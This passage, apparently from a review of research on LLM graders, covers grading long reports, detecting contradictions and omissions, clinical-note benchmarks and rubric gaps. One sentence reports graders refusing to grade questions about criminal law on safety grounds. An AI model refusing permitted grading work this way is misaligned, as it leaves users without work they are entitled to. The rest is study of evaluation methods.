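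Eight model versions graded the outputs in four settings: with no help, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's answer, and with both. Mean accuracy across the 32 combinations was 56.4%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%.

| Dataset | Texts | Mean length in tokens | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
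| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | 65% | Peaks at moderate length |
| RealDeepResearch | Research reports with original layout | 10,131 | 45% | Falls |
| SurGE | Scientific surveys | 28,758 | 56% (structure), 54% (content) | Falls |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 3,509 | 58% | No fall, rises for some models |
| VerifyBench | Long solutions with a final answer | 3,053 | 67% | Falls |
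| MA | Medical reviews, judged on insight | 4,764 | 50% | No clear pattern |

For five of the datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the grader and the experts have the same preference:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same preference}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The researchers calculate this for each task and then average over the tasks. If the grader scores each text separately, the text with the higher score counts as its preference. A tie counts as correct only if the experts also rated the texts as tied. For VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of final answers that the grader correctly labels as right or wrong.

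The rule on ties penalises graders that give many texts the same score. If experts give two reports 70 and 62 points and the grader gives both an 8, the grader is counted as wrong, just as if it had preferred the worse report. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 38% on DeepResearch Bench, worse than guessing, although its scores correlated positively with the experts' (0.28). Ties or failed requests probably explain the low accuracy. With a rubric, its accuracy rose to 69%, while the correlation rose only to 0.41. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from finer scores that tied less often.

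Averaged over all models, rubrics raised accuracy from 55% to 71% on DeepResearch Bench and from 42% to 48% on RealDeepResearch, but lowered it from 58% to 49% on the content of scientific surveys. Reference material raised the overall average from 53.3% to 58.7%, but about three quarters of the improvement on the datasets that had references came from VerifyBench, where the grader only has to compare a final answer with the correct one. Combining rubrics and references gave 57.9%, slightly less than references alone.

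The effect of length differed between datasets. Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset into four groups by length and measured the effect with four of the stronger models, without a rubric or reference. Any trend may partly come from the kind of text in each group. In SurGE, the simplest system for writing surveys produced about 2,000 tokens per survey and the most verbose about 47,000, so the shortest and longest groups also differ in which systems they compare.

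We cannot tell from a grader's low accuracy whether it missed a section, or which one, because the experts judged whole texts or broad qualities such as structure and insight. A grader could disagree with them because it overlooked the costs section or because it valued originality differently. It could also overlook the costs section in both reports and still choose the one the experts preferred.

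In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people scored it 5.87. In another case, an answer of about 14,000 tokens described a different technology from the one in the question. Qwen3-Max treated the two technologies as the same and scored the answer 8.85, while people scored it 5.37.

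Chen and colleagues attribute the catalyst score to the answer's apparent richness. The cases alone cannot establish that, because they did not test shorter versions of the same answers. Cutting the background and keeping the few relevant sentences would show whether the extra length had raised the score. Two selected examples also don't show how often this happens.

LongJudgeBench also includes requests that produced no valid judgement. Some exceeded the model's context window, especially when the prompt combined long outputs with a rubric and references. Four SurGE surveys together average about 115,000 tokens, which leaves little room in a 128,000-token window. In other cases, mainly questions about criminal law, the model refused to grade because of safety concerns. Chen and colleagues count all of these as wrong, which is reasonable for testing whether a system works in practice but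 doesn't separate texts the grader misjudged from those it never judged.

An overall rating can hide faulty sections even when length plays no role. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that most medical answers with the highest possible average rating for accuracy had an error in at least one section. The correlation between the overall rating and the share of faulty sections was only −0.39.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested the same problem with planted faults. The researchers altered one passage in each of 200 research reports, and a grader succeeded if it scored the original higher than the altered version. A tie again counted as a failure. The best grader, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5% of the reports, and the best openly available model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 46.5%. Some graders may have detected the fault but judged it too minor to change the score.

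### Grading one section at a time

If graders overlook passages in long documents, a natural response is to grade each section separately. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that explores topics and writes reports, does this. Its grader's reasoning had focused on different aspects of a report from run to run, and the focus was less predictable when the report was long. Each request contains the full report, followed by a second copy of the section to be graded. The grader then answers yes or no for each item on a list of good and bad attributes.

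This is focus sentence prompting on a larger scale. Every section is the subject of at least one request, and its text appears near the end of the input, where most models use it more reliably. The grader may still overlook some sentences, but it has less to overlook in 2,000 words than in 12,000.

Grading the school-meals report in six requests, each containing the full text, all 20 criteria and one section repeated, would take about 118,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for a single whole-rubric request. If repeated text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the six requests would cost as much as about 42,000 tokens at full price. Sending each section without the rest of the report would take only 22,000 tokens, but the grader might then misread a term that the methods section defines.

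The software also has to combine six verdicts on each criterion, and the right rule depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Rule |
|---|---|
| The report says how many schools left the study | Met if at least one section meets it |
| The report names no individual children | Met only if every section meets it |
| The report gives the same number of schools throughout | Needs a check across sections |
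| The recommendations address the stated limitations | Needs a check across sections |

The first rule makes wrong passes more likely. Suppose the report never says how many schools left, and the grader wrongly finds such a statement in 3% of sections. With six sections and independent errors, the report would pass 17% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>6</sup>). If the grader were asked to quote the sentence it found, a second request could check whether that sentence gives the number.

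Contradictions between sections are a more serious problem. Suppose the results section says that 54 schools completed the study, while the costs section says that 60 joined and 9 left, which would make 51. Each section is plausible on its own, so a grader that reads them separately has no basis for marking either as wrong.

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, tested this with 16 contradictions planted in four documents. One contract, for example, sends all disputes to arbitration but elsewhere sends disputes about termination to a Tokyo court. In one setup, a single model reviewed the whole document. In the other, five copies of the model each reviewed some of the sections without knowing about the others, and the system merged their reviews. Every model that could find the contradictions when working alone lost at least two thirds of that ability when the work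 was divided.

In the main experiment, the section names in the reviewers' instructions did not match the documents. Fukui corrected this and repeated the test on two documents with Claude Opus 4.7. A single reviewer found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%), while reviewers assigned different sections found 12 of 80 (15%). The model that checked the reviews saw only their first 8,000 characters, so if the merged reviews were longer, it may have missed some of the contradictions they reported. That could exaggerate the drop, but it probably doesn't explain most of it, since the design aimed to give the two halves of each contradiction to different reviewers.

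He and colleagues also got mixed results when they split documents into chunks. When they asked for all types of error at once, chunking raised the share of errors found from 28.5% to 38.0% but lowered the share of reported errors that were real from 36.9% to 14.6%. When they asked for one type of error per request, chunking instead lowered the share found from 36.7% to 29.4% and raised the share that were real from 15.8% to 32.2%. Whole documents with all error types in one request gave the best balance of the two measures. He and colleagues attribute this to errors that span distant parts of a document, which isolated chunks cannot reveal.

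Nomad and focus sentence prompting include the full document in every request, so their graders could in principle still detect a contradiction. It is uncertain whether they do, because Domhan and Zhu did not test for faults such as inconsistency across a document, and a prompt that focuses on one section may reduce attention to the others.

Adding a second pass for criteria that depend on several sections is therefore safer. In the simplest version, the grader receives the whole report and only those criteria. A strong model can find most planted contradictions this way, as Fukui's single reviewers did, at least in documents as long as Fukui's. For longer reports, the grader could first list the main figures and commitments in each section and then compare the lists, though it cannot compare anything it left out.

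Another option is to send every pair of sections in its own request. The school-meals report has 15 pairs, which would take about 95,000 tokens. Any two sections that contradict each other would then appear together in one request, and each request would contain only 4,000 words of the report. Token use rises quickly with the number of sections, since a report with 20 sections has 190 pairs. This method would also miss inconsistencies that involve three sections, such as a total in the recommendations that should equal the sum of figures in the results and the costs.

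Both passes may miss a section that the report should contain but doesn't. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge a similar limit in focus sentence prompting, where no request covers a sentence that the translator left out entirely.

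## Content that is missing from the document

If the school-meals report gives a wrong figure for staff costs, the grader can check the figure against another source and quote it as the fault. If the report leaves out kitchen equipment, the omission doesn't make any sentence wrong, so there is no faulty sentence to quote. To notice an omission, a grader needs an idea of what the document should contain.

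### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest version of this task. Models receive a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and must list the missing lines. The texts are poems, sequences of numbers and lists of changes to computer code, and the average prompt has about 5,000 tokens. A simple program could solve every item, but the best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of only 71.2%. The F1 score falls when a model misses a removed line or lists a line that was not removed.

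For comparison, the researchers added lines to the poems and code instead of deleting lines. Three models found nearly all the added lines in the poems, with F1 scores of about 99.5%, and scored at least 86.2% on code. The table shows how the same models did on deletions, with and without a marker in each gap.

| Model | Poems, no marker | Poems, gaps marked | Code, no marker | Code, gaps marked |
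|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 50.4% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% | 29.0% | 46.8% |

Part of the difference between insertions and deletions may come from what was inserted. The added lines were about Harry Potter characters, so a model could spot them in an old poem without comparing the two versions. Lines from the same poet would have made a fairer test.

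Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text. For each word it processes, the model compares a "query" with a "key" for every earlier word, and takes most information from the words whose keys match best. A deleted line has no key, so the model has nothing to attend to. They tested this idea by marking each gap with the words "missing line", which raised the three models' scores by an average of 41.9%.

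The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader, whatever the mechanism. The prompt also included the original text, so a model could in principle have checked each original line for a match in the copy. Markers aren't a practical remedy, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a report with a single gap may be harder to grade than one with many. They also did worse on poems when the instructions came after the two texts rather than before, with Claude's score falling from 78.8% to 66.1%. So although placing the criterion after the document helped models keep track of a question, it may work less well when the criterion is about missing content.

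These models are now old. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranks only the models from the original study. However, *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, includes a rerun with the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code it scored only 23% or 45%, depending on the prompt, mainly because it listed lines that weren't missing. It found at least 92.6% of the missing lines but listed 13 or 26 lines per item on average, when fewer than 4 were missing. The researchers ran the items in batches and repeated faulty ones, so the comparison with the 2025 results is inexact. Even so, current models can probably find most deleted lines when they can compare the text with a complete version.

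A grader seldom has a complete version of the document to compare against. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that solving their benchmark would not show that a model can notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument.

Models sometimes notice gaps more easily than false statements. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, flagged a missing fact in 94.7% of reading questions when the text left it open, but in only 52.7% when the text asserted it. One likely reason is that the model needs the fact to answer the question. A grader reading a finished solution doesn't need the missing piece in the same way. When models in the same study judged solutions, those with up to 7 billion parameters did not flag deleted steps more often than invented facts, and a 26-billion-parameter model flagged invented facts more often. Graders of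 every size passed many solutions with a deleted step.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran the most detailed test of omissions in realistic documents. They studied the kind of clinical note that an AI "scribe" drafts after listening to a medical consultation. A grader then compares the note with the transcript. In three earlier audits that the paper cites, human reviewers classed 54% to 86.3% of all errors in such notes as omissions.

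Testing a grader requires notes that are known to lack a particular fact. Public collections pair consultation transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but Fox and colleagues audited 98 of these notes and found that every one differed materially from its transcript. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If such a note were used as the answer key, its omissions would be treated as correct.

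The researchers therefore started from the transcripts of simulated consultations. For each one, a model listed the facts without seeing any note, and three other model requests checked the list. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, then made flawed copies of the repaired version, each with one fact removed or one piece of content added or altered.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts in the clean clinical notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal. It rejected the others mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

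The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, one clean and one flawed. The flawed note omits a fact in 298 pairs and has added or altered content in the other 202. The main analysis uses 495 pairs from 112 consultations. Of its 293 omissions, 150 remove the fact entirely, 86 leave a fragment of it nearby, and 57 leave it fully restated elsewhere in the note. Two models graded each missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.

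### Detection with and without the clean note

Fox and colleagues scored the graders in two ways. The *paired measure* is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{paired score} = \frac{\text{flawed note lower} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

One grader in the study scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired score was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

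In practice nobody has the clean version, so the *single-note measure* is closer to real use. The grader sees one note and either flags it or doesn't. Fox and colleagues report the grader's detection rate on notes with an omission and its false-alarm rate on clean notes. They call detection usable if the detection rate clearly exceeds the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

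The eight main graders all used the same model from the GPT family and returned one overall judgement, as in holistic grading. Some were told to check only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also had to check whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. Some judged each note once, and others judged it eight times, with software combining the answers.

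| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
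| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The graders in the first four rows unsurprisingly missed omissions, since their prompts didn't ask about them. The last four rows are more informative because those prompts asked about missing content, and the graders still did little better than chance. None of the eight detected omissions in single notes well enough to be useful.

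This is a problem for any rubric with a general completeness criterion. The clinical rubrics of Shah and colleagues require one, and their grader can compare against the transcript. According to these results, having the source is not enough if the grader is asked only whether anything is missing.

All 202 pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier round of construction, so the two halves of the benchmark are not perfectly matched. Fox and colleagues therefore tested the best of the eight graders on 300 texts from MEDEC, a separate collection in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. The grader scored 0.827 on the paired measure, which is lower than on the constructed errors but still far above its result on omissions.

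### Why the usual remedies failed

Adding completeness to the prompt raised the detection rate for incomplete notes from 1.0–9.6% to 4.7–42.3%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 1.5–8.9% to 5.7–32.1%. The grader flagged more notes overall without getting much better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones.

The MEDEC texts isolate this effect because they contain wrong statements but no omissions, so a completeness instruction shouldn't help. Adding one to a yes/no prompt still led the grader to flag more of the faulty texts (96.8%, up from 87.8%), but it also flagged more of the correct ones (72.9%, up from 52.8%). When Fox and colleagues compared scored versions of the two prompts at the same false-alarm rate of 10%, the detection rates were identical.

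Graders that gave a score flagged fewer notes of both kinds than graders that answered yes or no. Asking eight times raised the paired score for omissions by only 0.036 on average and hardly changed single-note detection, because the graders mostly lacked a signal.

One change of wording did better. Fox and colleagues tested a grader used in their company's product. Its prompt says that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions, above the researchers' limit of 10%.

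They also tried optimising prompts automatically with GEPA, a method in which a model tests a prompt on examples, rewrites it using a record of the mistakes, and keeps the new version if it scores better. The best prompt from an early search detected 23.0% of omissions with 21.9% false alarms. In a later search, the best prompt for a holistic grader did better than the original on the data used to select it, but on unseen notes it detected 11 of 131 omissions, compared with 17 for the original.

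### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy that worked replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions about whether a particular fact is present. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript. It doesn't see the note, so the note's gaps cannot influence the list. The average list had 39 facts.
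2. Another request removes facts that are duplicates or lack support in the transcript, and grades the rest by importance. About 38 facts remained on average.
3. The grader looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. For facts marked absent, it takes a second look and has to support its answer with quotations.
4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

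The same steps would work for the school-meals criterion "the report covers all major costs of the programme", provided that the grader also receives the programme's budget. Suppose the budget has five items:

| Item in the budget | Importance | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Food, £1,200,000 | Critical | Present |
| Kitchen staff, £900,000 | Critical | Present |
| Kitchen equipment, £300,000 | Critical | Absent |
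| Transport, £80,000 | Supporting | Present |
| Leaflets for parents, £2,000 | Peripheral | Absent |

The software returns "not met" because the report leaves out kitchen equipment. The missing leaflets don't affect the verdict because they aren't a major cost. The output lists the missing item so the report's author can check it quickly.

Grading facts by importance prevents many false alarms, because a clinical note is a summary and properly leaves out much of the conversation. In the study, a simpler checker that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not cover them all flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

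How the software combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it detects. On 131 notes with an omission, flagging notes whose share of present facts fell below a threshold detected 7.6%, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% from the same verdicts, both with 2.1% false alarms. The threshold detects fewer because one missing fact among 38 lowers the share by only 2.6 percentage points, and the share varies by more than that among clean notes. A rubric score has the same weakness if a critical omission counts no more than any other criterion.

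To find out which part of the pipeline helps, Fox and colleagues gave a holistic grader the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for a single score. They also tested several prompts with and without a *reasoning budget*, which lets the model think at length before answering. The table gives paired scores on the same 131 omissions.

| Grader | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One score, support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
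| The same, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's early winner | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Pipeline without the importance grades, a verdict per fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Having the list accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and giving separate verdicts accounts for the rest. If the only problem were that the model had nothing to attend to, the list should have solved most of it. The grader apparently also loses information when it combines its findings into one number. Even with the list, it used only four different scores for 198 notes.

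### The pipeline and the single prompt

An early winning prompt from GEPA's search instructed the grader to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, which was also the researchers' remedy. The prompt failed until the grader had a reasoning budget to carry out the instruction. The grader then gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged every note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. The table compares this method with the pipeline.

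| | Pipeline | Single optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, of which 200 have an omission, and the same rates apply. The pipeline would flag about 49 of the 200 and 22 of the other 800, while the single prompt would flag about 74 and 50. Both would miss more than 120 incomplete notes. Someone checking the single prompt's flags would have to compare each flagged note with its transcript, whereas someone checking the pipeline's flags would know what to look for.

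The pipeline's detection rate is low partly because its rule is meant to flag only critical facts, and almost half of the missing facts were not critical. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it also raised false alarms to 35.7%. The single prompt has no useful alternative setting either. Flagging only notes that score below 9 reduces false alarms to 0.9%, but it also reduces detection to 14.3%.

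The difference in cost is smaller than it looks. The pipeline's cost falls to $0.14 per note if several notes from one consultation share a list of facts. The researchers price the single prompt as one call, but its 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs. If $0.046 covers only one run, the vote would also cost about $0.14. Single runs had detection rates of 38.6% to 41.0% and false alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%.

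The pipeline does poorly on added or altered content because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the note. Anyone who uses it needs another grader to look for false statements. They could also run both of Fox and colleagues' methods, which often flag different notes. Together the two methods flagged notes from 84 of the 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the single prompt alone, but running both would also produce the false alarms of both.

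### Facts that remain elsewhere in the document

Neither method worked when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate.

In one consultation, the doctor found a positive Murphy's sign, a pain response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The clean note recorded it in the examination and cited it in the assessment. When Fox and colleagues removed both mentions, the holistic grader still passed the note, but the pipeline identified the missing finding. When they removed only the mention in the examination, every grader passed the note. The examination still read normally, but the assessment relied on a finding it no longer recorded.

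The information was still in the note, so whether the graders were right depends on what the criterion requires. If it requires only that the note mention the finding, "met" is correct. But readers often go straight to the section they need, and in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the remaining mention was under a different heading.

The school-meals report could have the same problem. Suppose its recommendations mention "the £300,000 already spent on ovens", but the costs section leaves out kitchen equipment and gives a total that is £300,000 too low. A grader that checks the whole report would find the equipment and mark it "present". Fox and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, checking coverage section by section. The criterion could require the costs section to include all major costs, and the grader could look for each item only in that section. The rubric's author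 would then have to know where each fact belongs.

### How well the study holds up

The most serious objection is that the benchmark may favour Fox and colleagues' pipeline. They built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, and the pipeline also lists facts from transcripts, using the same model.

They reply that the pipeline's success doesn't depend on sharing a model or prompts with the benchmark. The simpler checker that listed 62 facts used different prompts and a different model for the list, yet its paired score for omissions on the same pairs was 0.801, about as good as the pipeline's. The extraction method also recovered 646 of 650 facts that people wrote down when scripting a set of consultations. This count excludes 3 of the 30 consultations because their lists failed the checks.

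Neither reply settles whether a clinician would miss a listed fact if the note left it out. Fox, a physician and the lead author, therefore judged ten notes on which the pipeline and the best holistic grader disagreed, without knowing which grader had given which judgment, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. But Fox had also designed the study, and with only ten notes, the 95% confidence interval for the pipeline's success rate runs from 72% to 100%. Selecting only disagreements also leaves out every omission that neither grader caught.

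The same physician was less convinced by the pipeline's grades of importance. Fox reviewed ten missing facts that the pipeline had called critical and confirmed one as critical when grading blind and six after seeing more context, though all ten seemed clinically relevant. An independent clinician later applied the same written scale to other findings and matched 9 of 12 grades exactly. Nobody outside the author group has checked the graders' verdicts on the benchmark.

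The main results also come from graders answering without reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose this limit to reflect the cost and speed that companies accept. With a high reasoning budget, the plain completeness prompt's score on the paired measure rose from 0.570 to 0.670, about the same as the optimised prompt's 0.669. The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would then also give clean notes a perfect score, which is what made the optimised prompt usable on single notes. The finding that graders are close to chance on omissions therefore applies to quick answers, and a reasoning model with a simple prompt may do better than the graders in the main table.

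The gap between detecting additions and detecting omissions also appeared in a second family of models. Two of the eight prompts, run with a Gemini model, scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. But the better prompt detected 19.1% to 20.5% of omissions on single notes, with 0.9% to 3.6% false alarms, and no holistic grader in the main test came close to that. When Fox and colleagues ran their pipeline with Gemini, it detected 22.1% of omissions, against 16.5% for the simple prompt at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The pipeline's advantage was thus much smaller with Gemini. It is unclear whether this was due to the model or its reasoning, because Gemini does not allow reasoning to be switched off.

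The advantage shrank further on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran three graders on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), their companion study of commercial scribes. With the original settings, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. These false-alarm rates are upper limits, because the companion study probably missed faults in some of the notes it counted as sound. After the researchers lowered the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission, with 5.2% false alarms, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best holistic grader. They did not adjust the pipeline in the same way, so it is unknown whether it could be useful on real notes with a false-alarm rate below 10%. Still, 34 of the 45 flags it raised on notes with an omission named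 the fact that the companion study had verified as missing.

The authors also have a commercial interest. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation software, and they designed the pipeline themselves. But they included the grader from Composo's own product, which scored only 0.518 on omissions. They also published the benchmark, the prompts and the verdicts, except the verdicts on the commercial scribes' notes, so other groups can repeat most of the work.

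People may overlook many omissions and many errors, whereas models overlook mainly omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the planted errors. The task and documents were different, so this is only an indication.

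### When there is no source to list from

A grader can build a list from a transcript or a budget. Often there is no such source, and the grader has to rely on general knowledge. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, at about the same time as Fox and colleagues. Their graders judged whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question left out information the patient needed to stay safe.

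The study used 540 answers whose omissions clinicians had marked and 1,281 answers from the HealthBench medical conversations. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini) graded the answers on a three-point scale, on a five-point scale or with a checklist for each question. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen complete answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 means guessing.

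The graders' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians using them to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

Adding worked examples to the prompt made the graders flag many more answers, as the wording changes had in Fox and colleagues' study, but did not consistently help the graders separate good answers from bad. On HealthBench with the three-point scale, AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama but fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

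The checklist results are the most relevant to listing facts and then checking them. For the 540 answers, a model wrote the checklists from the question and two similar examples, and AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 with all three graders, about chance level. Checking items one by one did not help when the list came from a model's general knowledge. On HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the checklists, AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. However, the reference labels there came from GPT-4.1 applying the same checklists, so DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude this result from their analysis.

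Even when a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often had different reasons. GPT-5 Mini compared their explanations in these cases and classified 24.6% as full matches, 45.2% as partial matches and 30.2% as having nothing in common. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Revising the answer to satisfy the grader would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

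Most of the graders' mistakes were of two kinds. When they wrongly passed an incomplete answer, their explanations gave no sign that they had noticed the missing information in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the scale. When they wrongly flagged a complete answer, they mostly objected to the absence of something the clinician considered optional. A grader without a list may therefore fail the school-meals report for leaving out the leaflets and still not notice that kitchen equipment is missing.

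Models are also worse at writing a full list than at judging single items. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". When the models judged one word at a time, F1 was 0.60 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 0.77 for the largest. F1 fell to 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to list all the matching words at once. Reasoning closed this gap almost completely for GPT-5.1, but that task had a simple rule the model could apply to each word, whereas no such rule determines which costs a school-meals report should cover.

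Asking another model to review the list does little to catch omissions. In the same study, models that reviewed lists found planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The rubric's author should therefore name the costs in the "all major costs" criterion or attach the budget. If a model wrote the list, someone who knows such programmes should add any missing costs before grading starts, because the grader won't look for a cost that isn't on the list.

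## Qualities that no criterion in the rubric mentions

A grader won't look for a cost that isn't on its list, or for a quality that the rubric leaves out entirely. The second kind of omission is a *rubric gap*. The school-meals rubric has one because no criterion checks whether the recommendation fits the results. The report recommends an expansion that its own results don't support, but 20 correct verdicts still give it 60%. A second report with the same verdicts and a supported recommendation would get the same score.

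To find a quality that the rubric omits, someone has to compare the rubric with the task. Comparing the grader with human markers who use the same rubric won't reveal the omission, because both would return the same 20 verdicts, and the detection rate, balanced accuracy and kappa would all be perfect.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* uses the term "missing criteria" for cases where the task implies a checkable requirement that no criterion lets the grader assess. It also describes the opposite fault, in which a rubric makes points depend on something the task never asked for. Attempts to fix the first fault often cause the second.

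### Can a rubric be complete?

Twenty yes/no criteria allow 2<sup>20</sup> patterns of verdicts, or about a million. There are far more possible 12,000-word reports than that, so many different reports must share a pattern and receive the same score. Adding criteria can distinguish more reports, but any practical number would still leave many with the same pattern.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the remaining differences matter. Two reports with the same verdicts might differ only in their choice of synonyms. A rubric can cover everything important if the task's important requirements form a closed list, as they do for some tasks, such as checking that an application form has every required field.

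*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder case among its 11 professional tasks, which is to write the statement of facts for an appeal in a child-welfare case. Three legal experts spent about eight hours on a checklist of 41 items, which range from the date the welfare agency first contacted the family to the lower court's final ruling. Legal procedure determines many of the items, such as the dates of hearings and the statutory grounds for a decision.

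Even this list is open-ended, because its section on the family's background covers any facts that could help the court see the family's situation more favourably, and nobody can list those in advance. The task prompt also calls for an unbiased account with page citations, but none of the 41 items checks for bias or citations.

Another task is to explain the choices in a recipe for making a new material. Three models summarised what the explanations in five well-written papers covered. A doctoral student in materials science then revised their summaries and added key aspects that the models had left out. Several models can therefore miss the same requirement. Ruan and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that allowed a well-defined rubric, so rubrics for more open-ended work probably have larger gaps.

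### How the choice of checks changes the grade

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a grade depends on the rubric by grading the same documents with different checks. The documents were short security reports on 12 invented cloud systems. Each system had an inventory of its true state and two planted weaknesses that a report had to mention. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and nothing recorded who had opened them.

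For each system, the researchers used two correct reports and four flawed ones. The flawed reports omitted a weakness, invented one, attributed one to the wrong part of the system or overstated its consequences. The grader had the inventory, and a report passed only if it satisfied every check.

When the prompt contained no checks and asked only whether the report was correct, all three graders passed every correct report. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that omitted a weakness, while Haiku 5.5 passed 83.3% of them and Opus 5.5 passed 75.0%. The table shows Sonnet's results with checks.

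| Checks | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 written by the researchers | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| 4 written by the researchers | 95.8% | 74.0% |
| 6 written by the researchers | 95.8% | 100% |
| 12 written by Opus | 4.2% | 100% |

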